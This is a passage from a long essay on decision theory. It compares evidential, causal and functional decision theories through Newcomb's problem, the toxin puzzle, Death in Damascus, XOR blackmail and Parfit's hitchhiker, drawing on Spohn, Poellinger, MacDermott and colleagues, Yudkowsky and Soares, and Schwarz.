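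Causal information allows a more direct filter. The modified version of EDT in *Egan and Agents* tests for cases where the act is correlated with a state that it does not influence, and where EDT would therefore mislead the agent. In those cases, the agent calculates with fictional conditional credences that are the same for every act. This removes the correlations with the termites and the lesion, but it also removes the correlation with the prediction, which the choice does not influence either. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The modified theory also loses one of EDT's main attractions, that it needs no concept of causation.

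### Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

An evidentialist could accept the advice to pay, since everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house, while everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. One-boxers use a similar comparison when they point out that they are much richer than two-boxers. But a one-boxer can trust that comparison and still reject the one among people who received the letter. Everyone in Newcomb's problem faces the boxes, whatever they are going to choose, while whether people receive the letter depends on what they would do.

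EDT gives this verdict if the agent evaluates policies before the letter arrives. If 1% of houses have termites, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing. For any probability *t* of termites, paying costs an extra $1,000(1 − *t*) in expectation. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is still the better policy if the agent chooses before the prediction. John would also reject a policy of paying if he considered it before the first light, because his chance of torture would be 50% whether or not he adopted it.

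But the homeowner is already holding the letter. Standard EDT takes the letter into account before evaluating the acts, so it recommends refusing only if the homeowner has already committed to refusing. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a forum post about a version in which the agent can see into both boxes, says that such a commitment requires the agent to fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit before learning the crucial information. Few homeowners will have thought about how to answer such a letter before one arrives.

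Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives, before anyone had made any predictions, even if they never made an actual commitment. A homeowner who follows it can refuse even after reading the letter. But the theory sometimes requires agents to ignore what they can plainly see. If both boxes are transparent and full, the agent must leave the $1,000 behind because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, followers of both EDT and CDT would have committed in advance to taking only one box.

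Choosing policies in advance does not solve the smoking lesion either. If the lesion has been there since birth, it could influence which policy a person adopts, so adopting a policy of not smoking might itself be evidence that the person lacks the lesion. An evidentialist who wants to smoke, take one box and refuse to pay therefore needs the tickle defence for the lesion and early policies for the two predictors. The tickle defence cannot then justify two-boxing, because a policy adopted before the prediction influences the prediction. But because of that influence, CDT would recommend the same policy, so a one-boxer who relies on early policies no longer needs to treat a choice as evidence of something it cannot influence.

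## Can the decision be a common cause of the act and the prediction?

CDT can recommend one-boxing as a policy adopted before the prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn applies similar reasoning to the decision itself. If the agent has already decided when the predictor observes them, the decision can cause both the prediction and the later act. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 but had come to find the usual answer to "why ain'cha rich?" self-pitying.

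### Adding the decision to the graph

Spohn begins with the graph that causal decision theorists normally use for the agent's choice:

```
      act        prediction
         \        /
          v      v
           money
```

In the graph, no arrow runs into the act, because the agent is about to choose it, and no arrow connects the act to the prediction. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The graph leaves out the decision that produces the act. Spohn uses "decision" to mean the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He adds the decision as a variable and calls the result a reflexive decision graph, because the agent's model of the situation now includes their own decision.

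The recommendation depends on where the decision goes. Eells, whose tickle defence the previous section described, put an unknown factor X behind both the decision and the prediction:

```
            X
          /   \
         v     v
   decision   prediction
        |        |
        v        |
       act       |
         \       |
          v      v
           money
```

An agent who knows their own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from carrying it out, so Eells's agent takes both boxes.

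Spohn removes X and lets the decision do its work:

```
         decision
         /      \
        v        v
      act     prediction
         \      /
          v    v
          money
```

Suppose the agent always carries out the decision and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Deciding to one-box then gives a 99% chance of the million, and deciding to two-box gives a 1% chance. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's, but here they measure the decision's effects. Every arrow in the graph still runs forwards in time. In Eells's graph, changing the decision would not change the prediction, so deciding to two-box would be worth $1,000 more than deciding to one-box.

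### How an arrow from act to prediction appears

Spohn also wants to explain how the agent can reason correctly with a graph that omits the decision. If we drop a common cause of two variables from a graph, the variables remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Under Spohn's general rule, this arrow runs from the earlier variable to the later one, which in Newcomb's problem would be from the prediction to the act. But CDT deletes all arrows into an act before evaluating it, so this one would disappear and the agent would two-box.

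Spohn therefore changes the rule for the case where the dropped variable is the agent's own decision. The new arrow then always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came first:

```
      act -------> prediction
         \          /
          v        v
            money
```

The arrow from the act to the prediction remains after the deletion, and one-boxing is the recommended choice on the resulting graph. If the arrow represented ordinary causation, the act would influence the past. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow", which indicates only that the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction.

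Spohn defends the change by arguing that timing should not matter. If a decision had a side effect that occurred after the act, the general rule would require an arrow from the act to the side effect, and the agent would take it into account. Spohn sees no reason to treat an earlier side effect differently. A two-boxer could also treat the two alike by ignoring both, but this would leave out something the decision causes. The shadow arrow is thus a sound shortcut for an agent who is still deciding when the predictor observes them, but for an agent who decides later, there is no such effect to record.

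Spohn accepts Eells's condition that agents know their own decision situation. This creates a problem because in Spohn's graph too, once the decision is known, the act is no further evidence about the prediction. When he reduces the graph, he therefore removes the agent's certainty about the decision and the resulting probabilities for acts. Like Levi, he holds that these beliefs play no part in forming the intention.

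### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, is a clearer case because the reward explicitly depends on an early intention. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers someone $10,000 one evening if, by midnight, they intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A "cerebroscope", a device that detects intentions, determines whether they get the money. Whether they drink the toxin does not affect the reward.

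By noon the cerebroscope has already given its reading, so drinking will only make the person ill. The person can foresee this at midnight, and it seems that nobody could sincerely intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do.

Suppose the person would pay $500 to avoid the illness. If they put off the decision until noon, not drinking is better by $500, whatever the reading was. If they decide before midnight, the decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. Spohn concludes that a rational person decides to drink and does so at noon.

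*A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem* explains why nobody can plan to intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then change their mind in the morning. Someone who plans to drop the intention later does not have it at midnight. Spohn builds the same point into his definition of a decision, which includes refusing to reconsider. He imagines a woman who promises to marry and changes her mind two weeks later. An onlooker can say that she honestly decided twice, but if she had foreseen the second decision when she made the first, the first would not have been a decision.

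This explains how a person could win the money, but it leaves open whether they should drink if they do reconsider at noon. A new decision made then cannot affect the reading, so by Spohn's own method they should pour the toxin away. His argument for drinking applies to someone who never reopens the question. This is ordinary behaviour, as when someone gets up and carries out last night's plan without thinking again.

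A decision can have effects other than the act. Spohn points out that people reveal their intentions through gestures and facial expressions, and says that his whole argument depends on such side effects being possible. A predictor could use them as a cerebroscope would.

### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three versions of the smoking case to show which correlations he would let affect a choice:

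| What causes the cancer | How smoking and cancer are connected | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | The act causes the cancer | Don't smoke |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | A common cause lies behind the decision | Smoke, if you want to |
| The desire to smoke, by a route other than smoking | The desire causes both | Don't smoke, and don't have the desire |

The story with the gene is essentially the original smoking lesion problem and has the form of Eells's graph, while the story with the harmful desire has the form of Spohn's. Spohn disregards a purely evidential connection between an act and an outcome, however strong, unless the common cause is the decision itself, because the agent then produces the outcome by deciding. This distinguishes the predictor from the gene without relying on the reliability of the correlation, and it is why Spohn still considers himself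 a causal decision theorist.

The story about the desire is less convincing than the rule it illustrates. People rarely choose their desires. Someone who has the desire has already been exposed to any harm it does, and refusing a cigarette would not undo that exposure. Spohn answers that a rational person who knew the causal facts would not have the desire, but this assumes that desires respond to such reasoning. The example would work better if the harm came from making the decision to smoke, for instance because deciding released a dangerous hormone. An agent could then avoid the harm by deciding not to smoke, and CDT would advise doing so.

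### Can someone decide before thinking about the problem?

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In the usual story of Newcomb's problem, however, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has acted, so the decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account, but insists that it is the only one.

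He replies that an agent can begin deliberating late and still have decided early. He compares decisions with beliefs. Most people have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, but they had made up their minds long before anyone raised the question. Similarly, he says, people who reflect on what to do often find that they were already committed. A rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along, and the predictor could see this from the agent's consistent rationality.

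The comparison shows that someone can be disposed to answer a question they have never considered, but not that they have decided anything. If yesterday's state was only a disposition, and today's deliberation turns it into a decision, then the disposition causes both the prediction and the decision. That is Eells's graph, with the disposition as X. By Spohn's own rule, the agent should then take both boxes. To get his own graph, Spohn has to count the disposition as the decision, but then the agent at the boxes is finding out what they decided and has nothing left to choose.

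Viger and colleagues propose an amendment that treats a decision as a process extended over time, whose first stage is the common cause. They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, so it cannot affect the shot. But an injured golfer who plans to stop swinging on impact will hit the ball badly, because the parts of a swing are not independent. In the same way, they argue, a player who will not follow through at the boxes will already have shown this at the interview.

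The amendment handles last-minute changes of mind well. A player might convince themselves that they will one-box, infer that the predictor must have been convinced too, and then take both boxes. A good predictor will usually have seen signs that the player would do this. The proposal also gives a sensible answer when the player falls ill and a friend takes their place. The friend's choice has no connection with the interview, so the friend should take both boxes.

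But the golfer chooses how to swing before the club reaches the ball. Similarly, a player who knew the rules before the interview could commit to one box then, as CDT would also advise. The same is true of someone who read about Newcomb's problem years ago and decided then what they would do. But if a player first hears of the game at the boxes, the part of the process that influenced the predictor included no choice about boxes. Viger and his co-authors concede that the final choice does not cause the million to be there and that it reveals what kind of person the player is.

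The idea is harder to defend when the prediction was made in the remote past. Viger and his co-authors say that the predictor would then foresee a long causal chain, and only the very end of it would be part of the player's decision. The common cause would therefore lie outside the decision process, however far that process is extended. Spohn's rule would exclude the correlation, just as it excludes the one with the gene.

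### A link that is not causal

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, replies to Spohn with a model that also recommends one-boxing but needs no early decision. The model adds non-causal links, which Poellinger calls "epistemic contours", to an ordinary causal graph. These links have no direction, and they pair each value of one variable with exactly one value of the other. Such a link could connect a temperature in Celsius with the same temperature in Fahrenheit, or lightning with an electrostatic discharge. Changing one changes the other, though neither causes the other.

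In his thesis, Poellinger joins the act to the prediction in this way:

```
      decision
         |
         v
        act  - - - - - -  prediction
         |               (non-causal link)
         |                    |
         |                    v
         |              filling the box
          \                  /
           v                v
                 money
```

Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the decision to the act, as in any causal graph, but leaves in place the non-causal link between the act and the prediction. Setting the act to one-boxing therefore sets the prediction to one-boxing too, so the box is full. Because the prediction is linked to what the agent finally does, it does not matter when they decided or how often they changed their mind.

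Poellinger objects that Spohn adds an earlier commitment to Nozick's story and turns choosing into discovering what one was already inclined to do. Poellinger also argues that the shadow arrow needs explaining, and that explaining it by another decision behind it starts a regress. Finally, if the agent only observes how values spread through the graph, Poellinger argues, the reasoning is still evidential.

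The complaint about discovery is the same difficulty that Spohn partly concedes. The other two complaints are easier to answer. The shadow arrow stands for the decision that the smaller graph left out, so it does not need a further one. And an agent can evaluate the graph causally by supposing a different decision and following its effects, as in the calculation above.

Poellinger's own link is harder to justify. The two temperatures are one quantity on two scales, and lightning is the electrostatic discharge under another name. A prediction and an act are separate events, often a day apart, and one could in principle occur without the other. The link also requires a perfect match, so a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time would need different treatment. Above all, two-boxers hold that the prediction would stay the same if the agent acted differently. The model assumes the opposite by letting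 the link survive intervention, so it expresses the one-boxer's view without giving a two-boxer a reason to accept it.

It is also unclear why a gene could not have such a link to an act. Poellinger suggests that medical cases differ because research could uncover the true common cause, and free deliberation would remove its influence. But research could also uncover how a predictor works, such as by using brain scans. The connection between the prediction and the act would then have a common cause too, and by the same reasoning deliberation should remove that connection.

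Physics gives a more serious reason to doubt that every correlation has an ordinary common cause. Measurements on entangled particles far apart can give correlated results. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered theories that explain these correlations by a shared earlier factor K, with no influence between the two places. If A and B are the choices of measurement and *a* and *b* the results, these theories require that P(*a*, *b* | A, B) = Σ P(K) × P(*a* | A, K) × P(*b* | B, K). Bell proved that no formula of this kind can give all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* points out that CDT uses a formula of the same form to calculate probabilities, because its dependency hypotheses are supposed to screen off an act from everything it does not influence. The paper argues that an agent who follows CDT, and gives any credence to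 certain causal accounts of quantum phenomena, should bet against quantum mechanics in some feasible games, no matter how much evidence they collect. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by allowing that the distant measurements influence each other, so the argument applies to CDT combined with particular views of causation. It gives no reason to think that a human predictor's success lacks an ordinary common cause, but it means that Spohn and Eells cannot treat the existence of such a cause as a law without exceptions.

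### Making the decision rule a variable

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, also place something behind the act that can influence the prediction. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. An accurate predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's rule:

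```
   decision rule -----> predictor's mechanism
         |                       |
         v                       v
        act                 prediction
           \                  /
            v                v
                  money
```

CDT intervenes on the act, which breaks the act's link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. Intervening on the rule instead changes both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing is better. Unlike Spohn's decision, a rule can exist before the agent has heard of the problem. For example, a chess program has a rule for positions it has never processed, and a predictor could work out the program's next move from its code.

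A rule also makes sense of the version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it, and is right 99% of the time. An agent whose rule is to take one box if it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. An agent who always takes both expects $11,000. A theory can recommend one-boxing to an agent who sees the million only if it evaluates the whole rule without taking into account what the agent has seen, as Meacham's cohesive decision theory does. MacDermott and his co-authors call such theories updateless.

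Viger and his co-authors thought this version incoherent because a player could always prove the predictor wrong by taking both boxes on seeing the million and only the empty box otherwise. In the mechanised graph, the prediction concerns only what the player would do on seeing the million. The predictor can correctly foresee that this player would then take both boxes, and can therefore leave out the million. The player then takes only the empty box, which does not contradict the prediction.

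The framework can also represent a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories across the three cases:

| Theory | What the agent is treated as setting | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act, given what the agent sees | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | The agent's own rule | one box | one box | defect |
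| Functional decision theory | The rule, wherever it operates | one box | one box | cooperate |
| "Updateful" functional decision theory | The act, which is treated as affecting the rule | one box | two boxes | cooperate |

MacDermott and his co-authors see some similarity between Spohn's proposal and the theory in the last row. That theory reverses the arrow between the rule and the act, so choosing an act affects the rule and, through it, the prediction. Spohn's shadow arrow also leads from the act to the prediction, but he explains it by an earlier decision that physically causes both. The reversed arrow instead stands for a logical connection between the act and the rule. MacDermott and his co-authors say that nobody has yet explained how an agent could learn about such connections from observation or experiment.

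Updateless CDT does not have this problem. If a researcher assigned rules to agents at random before the predictor examined them, agents with a one-boxing rule would win more. To test CDT's advice, the researcher would instead assign acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee, and agents told to two-box would win $1,000 more on average. Both experiments would give correct results, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which experiment resembles an agent's own choice. For someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction, the random assignment of acts matches the timing of their choice more closely.

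The identical programs show the limits of an ordinary common cause as an argument for one-boxing. The shared source code causes both agents' rules, but changing how one copy runs does not physically change the other, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. Spohn's 2012 rule, which relies on the decision causing the prediction, does not support cooperation either, because neither agent's decision causes the other's and their common cause lies further back. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), Spohn had tried to justify cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, but he did so by introducing a new kind of equilibrium in which the players' acts may be correlated.

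## Can the act and the prediction depend on the same computation?

Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with an identical program, even though neither copy's choice causes the other's. On this theory, both choices depend on what the program's function outputs for this input, which is a mathematical fact and not an event in either machine. The theory treats a good predictor in much the same way, because modeling an agent's reasoning means working out what that reasoning will conclude.

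### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them. But anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

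Each calculator's display depends on the sum, not on the other calculator's display. If a cosmic ray changed one calculator's answer, the other would still show 7336. The match is therefore only as reliable as the calculators. Similarly, a predictor's model of an agent can be good without being perfect.

On this account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different, because the display influences what the scribe writes. Correlation alone is not enough for either kind of dependence. If one of the two calculators that both happened to be pink, from the discussion of coincidences, had been a different colour, the other would still have been pink.

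Subjunctive dependence does not require an ordinary common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Their answers agree, but no shared event explains why. Any two calculators on Earth, by contrast, owe their design to much of the same history. Newcomb's problem usually involves an ordinary common cause as well, because the predictor has examined the agent. The theory's distinctive claim is that an agent who imagines choosing differently should imagine the prediction changing too.

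### From timeless to functional decision theory

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, agents should choose as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out. In 2017, he and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory (FDT), which has nearly the same form as CDT. In a 2020 philosophy journal paper on Death in Damascus, Soares and Levinstein sum up FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Yudkowsky and Soares list similar earlier proposals, including those of Spohn, Meacham and the philosopher David Gauthier, and a 2009 post by Wei Dai on the forum Less Wrong.

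The slogan describes a change to CDT's formula. Let V be the payoff, P the agent's credences, G the agent's graph of what depends on what, and x what the agent has observed. The two theories choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of:

- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

E stands for the expected value, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's own decision procedure when it starts from those credences, that graph and that observation. An agent can apply the FDT formula in four steps:

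1. Add a variable to the graph for the output of the procedure.
2. Draw arrows from this variable to the agent's act and to anything else that computes or models the same procedure.
3. Set the variable to each possible act in turn, and update only what lies downstream of it.
4. Compare the expected payoffs and do the act that came out best.

The calculation refers to the procedure performing it, but it is not circular, because the agent needs only a name for the output and does not have to know in advance what the output will be. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene on how a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

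The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent takes what it has seen as given and then evaluates its acts. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, such as the output on seeing a full box, but does not hold the observation fixed when it imagines that output changing.

The theory's results depend mostly on which arrows are drawn, but the theory doesn't explain how to draw them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also lack a full account of what it means to suppose that a function gives an output it does not give. The theory's results below all start from a graph that someone has already drawn.

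### Newcomb's problem

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph with the procedure at the top:

```
      output of the procedure
          /           \
         v             v
        act        prediction
          \           /
           v         v
             payoff
```

Setting the function's output to one-boxing makes the agent take one box and gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to two-boxing makes the agent take both and lowers that chance to 1%. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures by treating the act as evidence, and so does Spohn's account, which uses a graph of the same shape with the agent's decision at the top. But Spohn's account requires the decision to happen before the prediction, which is a problem if the agent first hears about the boxes afterwards. A function's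 output does not occur at a particular time, so FDT gives the same advice however late the agent starts to deliberate.

An FDT agent who follows this reasoning will be nearly certain to one-box, and so about 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives the agent no reason to take both boxes, because it would take both only if the procedure output two-boxing, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. So when the agent imagines two-boxing, it imagines that the million is probably missing, even though it believes the million is there.

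This account does not require a signal to travel back in time, or the agent to believe in one. But it does not refute the two-boxer, who denies that an agent should imagine the contents of the box varying with the choice when they are already settled.

### A different notion of dominance

Two-boxing dominates one-boxing if we hold the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this means imagining that the same procedure produces a different act. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

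They propose another definition, on which act *a* dominates act *b* if, with all relevant subjunctive dependencies held fixed, changing the procedure's output from *b* to *a* is sometimes better and never worse. If the predictor is perfect, one-boxing dominates, because it pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, then in the 1% of cases where the prediction is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, as in Nozick's second table. Neither act then dominates, so FDT has to rely on expected value.

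Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that each way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance, so we cannot use dominance to decide between the theories. This applies to their own version too.

Soares and Levinstein designed a case in which the two notions give very different advice. Death has predicted where a person will be tomorrow and will go there. The person can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, and dying on Olympus brings a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. The net payoffs are:

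| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Aleppo and Damascus each pay more than Olympus in every column, so CDT rules out climbing Olympus. But Death predicts perfectly, so only the diagonal outcomes of $0, $0 and $500 ever happen. An agent following FDT compares those three and climbs, as does one following EDT.

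Soares and Levinstein think the right answer is clearer here than in Newcomb's problem. The example makes causal decision theory's advice look worse, but someone who accepts Lewis's reply about the missing million in Newcomb's problem can give the same reply here. If Death is waiting in Damascus, the $500 was never available to the person who stayed there, and climbing would have cost them a dollar.

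Soares and Levinstein use a case from Ahmed to make a related point. The person can again choose between Damascus and Aleppo, or pay $1 for a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Using the coin gives a 50% chance of survival, worth $499 after the price. An agent following CDT will not buy it, because whatever the agent's credence about where Death is, at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for free. An agent following FDT values both cities at $0 and buys the coin. They allow that some other version of CDT might also lead an agent to buy it, whereas every standard version implies rejecting the climb.

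### Smoking without an arrow to the cancer

In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from the procedure's output to the cancer. Unlike a predictor's forecast, the lesion does not depend on what the agent will decide, so changing the output does not change the chance of cancer.

They have to say more about how the lesion affects the act. A mathematical function gives the same output for the same input whether or not anyone has a lesion, so the lesion cannot change the output. They suppose that it changes the agent's preferences, and so which procedure the agent runs. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it at −$1. The agent cannot tell which preferences they have.

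Consider the procedure that runs in people with the lesion. Let *p* be the agent's credence in having the lesion, and *s* the credence that the other procedure would output smoking. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and its probability is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it. The two outputs are then worth:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + $1,000*s*)
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + $1,000*s*)

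Smoking is better by $1,000*p*, where $1,000 is the value of smoking and *p* is the probability that this procedure controls the act. If *p* is a half, the margin is $500. The margin under CDT was $1,000 because CDT sets the act directly, whichever procedure would have produced it.

FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, without requiring the agent to notice an urge or test a decision for ratifiability. It also recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, where the output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. An evidentialist needed two separate devices to get all three results. FDT gets them by applying one formula to three different graphs, so the results are only as reliable as the judgments used to draw the graphs.

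An example from Joyce shows how much the graph matters. A person with a gun is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One in five people has a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and one in ten of the others do, so two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion.

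Soares and Levinstein say that this description leaves out something an FDT agent needs to know, which is how the lesion and the procedure jointly produce the act. In the version they work through, some people shoot or abstain automatically, and the procedure controls everyone else. The probability that the procedure controls a person's act is 1 − *y*, whether or not the person has the lesion. Shooting is then worth (1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2 − 2*y*, and FDT recommends it. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but only because the lesion makes some of them shoot whatever the procedure recommends. Soares and Levinstein accept that the correct answer could be different if the story were filled in another way.

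### When the agent can see the million

FDT gives more surprising advice in the transparent-box problem, where the million is there if and only if the predictor expects the agent to take only one box on seeing it. When the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000, but FDT recommends leaving it.

The agent now has two outputs to consider, one for seeing a full box and one for seeing an empty box. The prediction determines which box the agent sees, and therefore which output controls the act. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing the empty one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the output on seeing the million gives these results:

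| Output on seeing the million | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Box full: $1,000,000 | Box empty: $1,000*q* | $990,000 + $10*q* |
| Take both boxes | Box empty: $1,000*q* | Box full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990*q* |

Yudkowsky and Soares's paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00". An agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000, so *q* should be 1. This gives $990,010 and $11,000, the same as the mechanised graph. The agent averages $10 more than with an opaque box because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges can see the mistake and take the $1,000.

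These totals include the chance that the box is empty, although the agent can see that it is full. If the agent took the full box as given, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The "updateful" version of FDT in MacDermott and colleagues' comparison does take it as given, so it two-boxes. A person could therefore accept that the prediction depends on the same computation as the act, and one-box in the original problem, without accepting the advice to one-box when the box is visibly full.

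Yudkowsky and Soares defend it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the stranded person, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. People who know they will follow that recommendation cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind.

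Under FDT, the output "pay" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, and the output "refuse" has one of $990,000, so the passenger pays. The problem has the same structure as the one with transparent boxes, with the lift into the city in place of the visible million. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told. They admit that the driver's story also has moral overtones, since refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the passenger's life. A causal decision theorist could therefore say that the passenger should pay out of gratitude, which would be no reason to leave $1,000 in a box.

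In their other main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the commitment to one-boxing that followers of CDT and EDT would make in advance. EDT agents would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do it predictably without being bound. The causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce disagree, and accept that a rational agent may commit to something and later have no reason to do it.

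### Paying a blackmailer

In a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published objections he had raised while refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He mainly objects that FDT ignores the agent's actual situation. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain that nothing like this will happen to them again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Schwarz says that of course the victim should pay. FDT advises refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to get blackmailed. But the victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

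However, FDT does not always recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. If payers are always blackmailed and refusers are blackmailed by mistake with probability *e*, refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average, so FDT refuses only when *e* is below one in a thousand. At Schwarz's price of $1, with the same cost of ruin, *e* would have to be below one in a million, so an FDT agent would pay unless the predictor were extraordinarily accurate.

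This makes the disagreement rarer but does not remove it. When *e* is low enough, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should refuse even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Schwarz also points out that the theory then evaluates refusing mainly by situations in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse. He concedes that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

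A reader of the post passed on an argument from Less Wrong that someone reading the letter cannot assume they are the real victim, since they may be the hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The argument is more plausible if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation with experiences like the victim's. But then refusing inside the simulation would cause the blackmailer not to send the real letter, so a CDT agent who might be in the simulation and cared about the real victim could also refuse. The argument therefore does not show that anyone needs FDT.

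### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results, since its followers usually get the million and followers of CDT usually do not. Schwarz replies, much as two-boxers do in the original problem, that which theory does better depends on which people we compare. Among people who have received the blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better when the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation.

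Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the engineer's choice would depend on the environment, because someone might offer worse options to agents who use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. Roughly, they count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

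They have not found a precise definition of fairness, and they illustrate the difficulty with a game that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, though the rule is stated only in terms of behaviour. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. An evidential decision theorist would interpret "depends" in another way, and EDT would then often do better than FDT. So the claim that FDT wins all fair problems already relies on FDT's view of what depends on the agent.

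An engineer could also get some of FDT's benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as her own. Staying silent then leads to a total of two years if the other twin is silent and ten if she confesses, while confessing leads to a total of ten either way, so CDT recommends silence. Likewise, a proud CDT agent who would rather expose a blackmailer than submit would refuse to pay. Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced cooperation and defiance in this way. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he considers such situations too rare to matter much to the design.

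### The Procreation case

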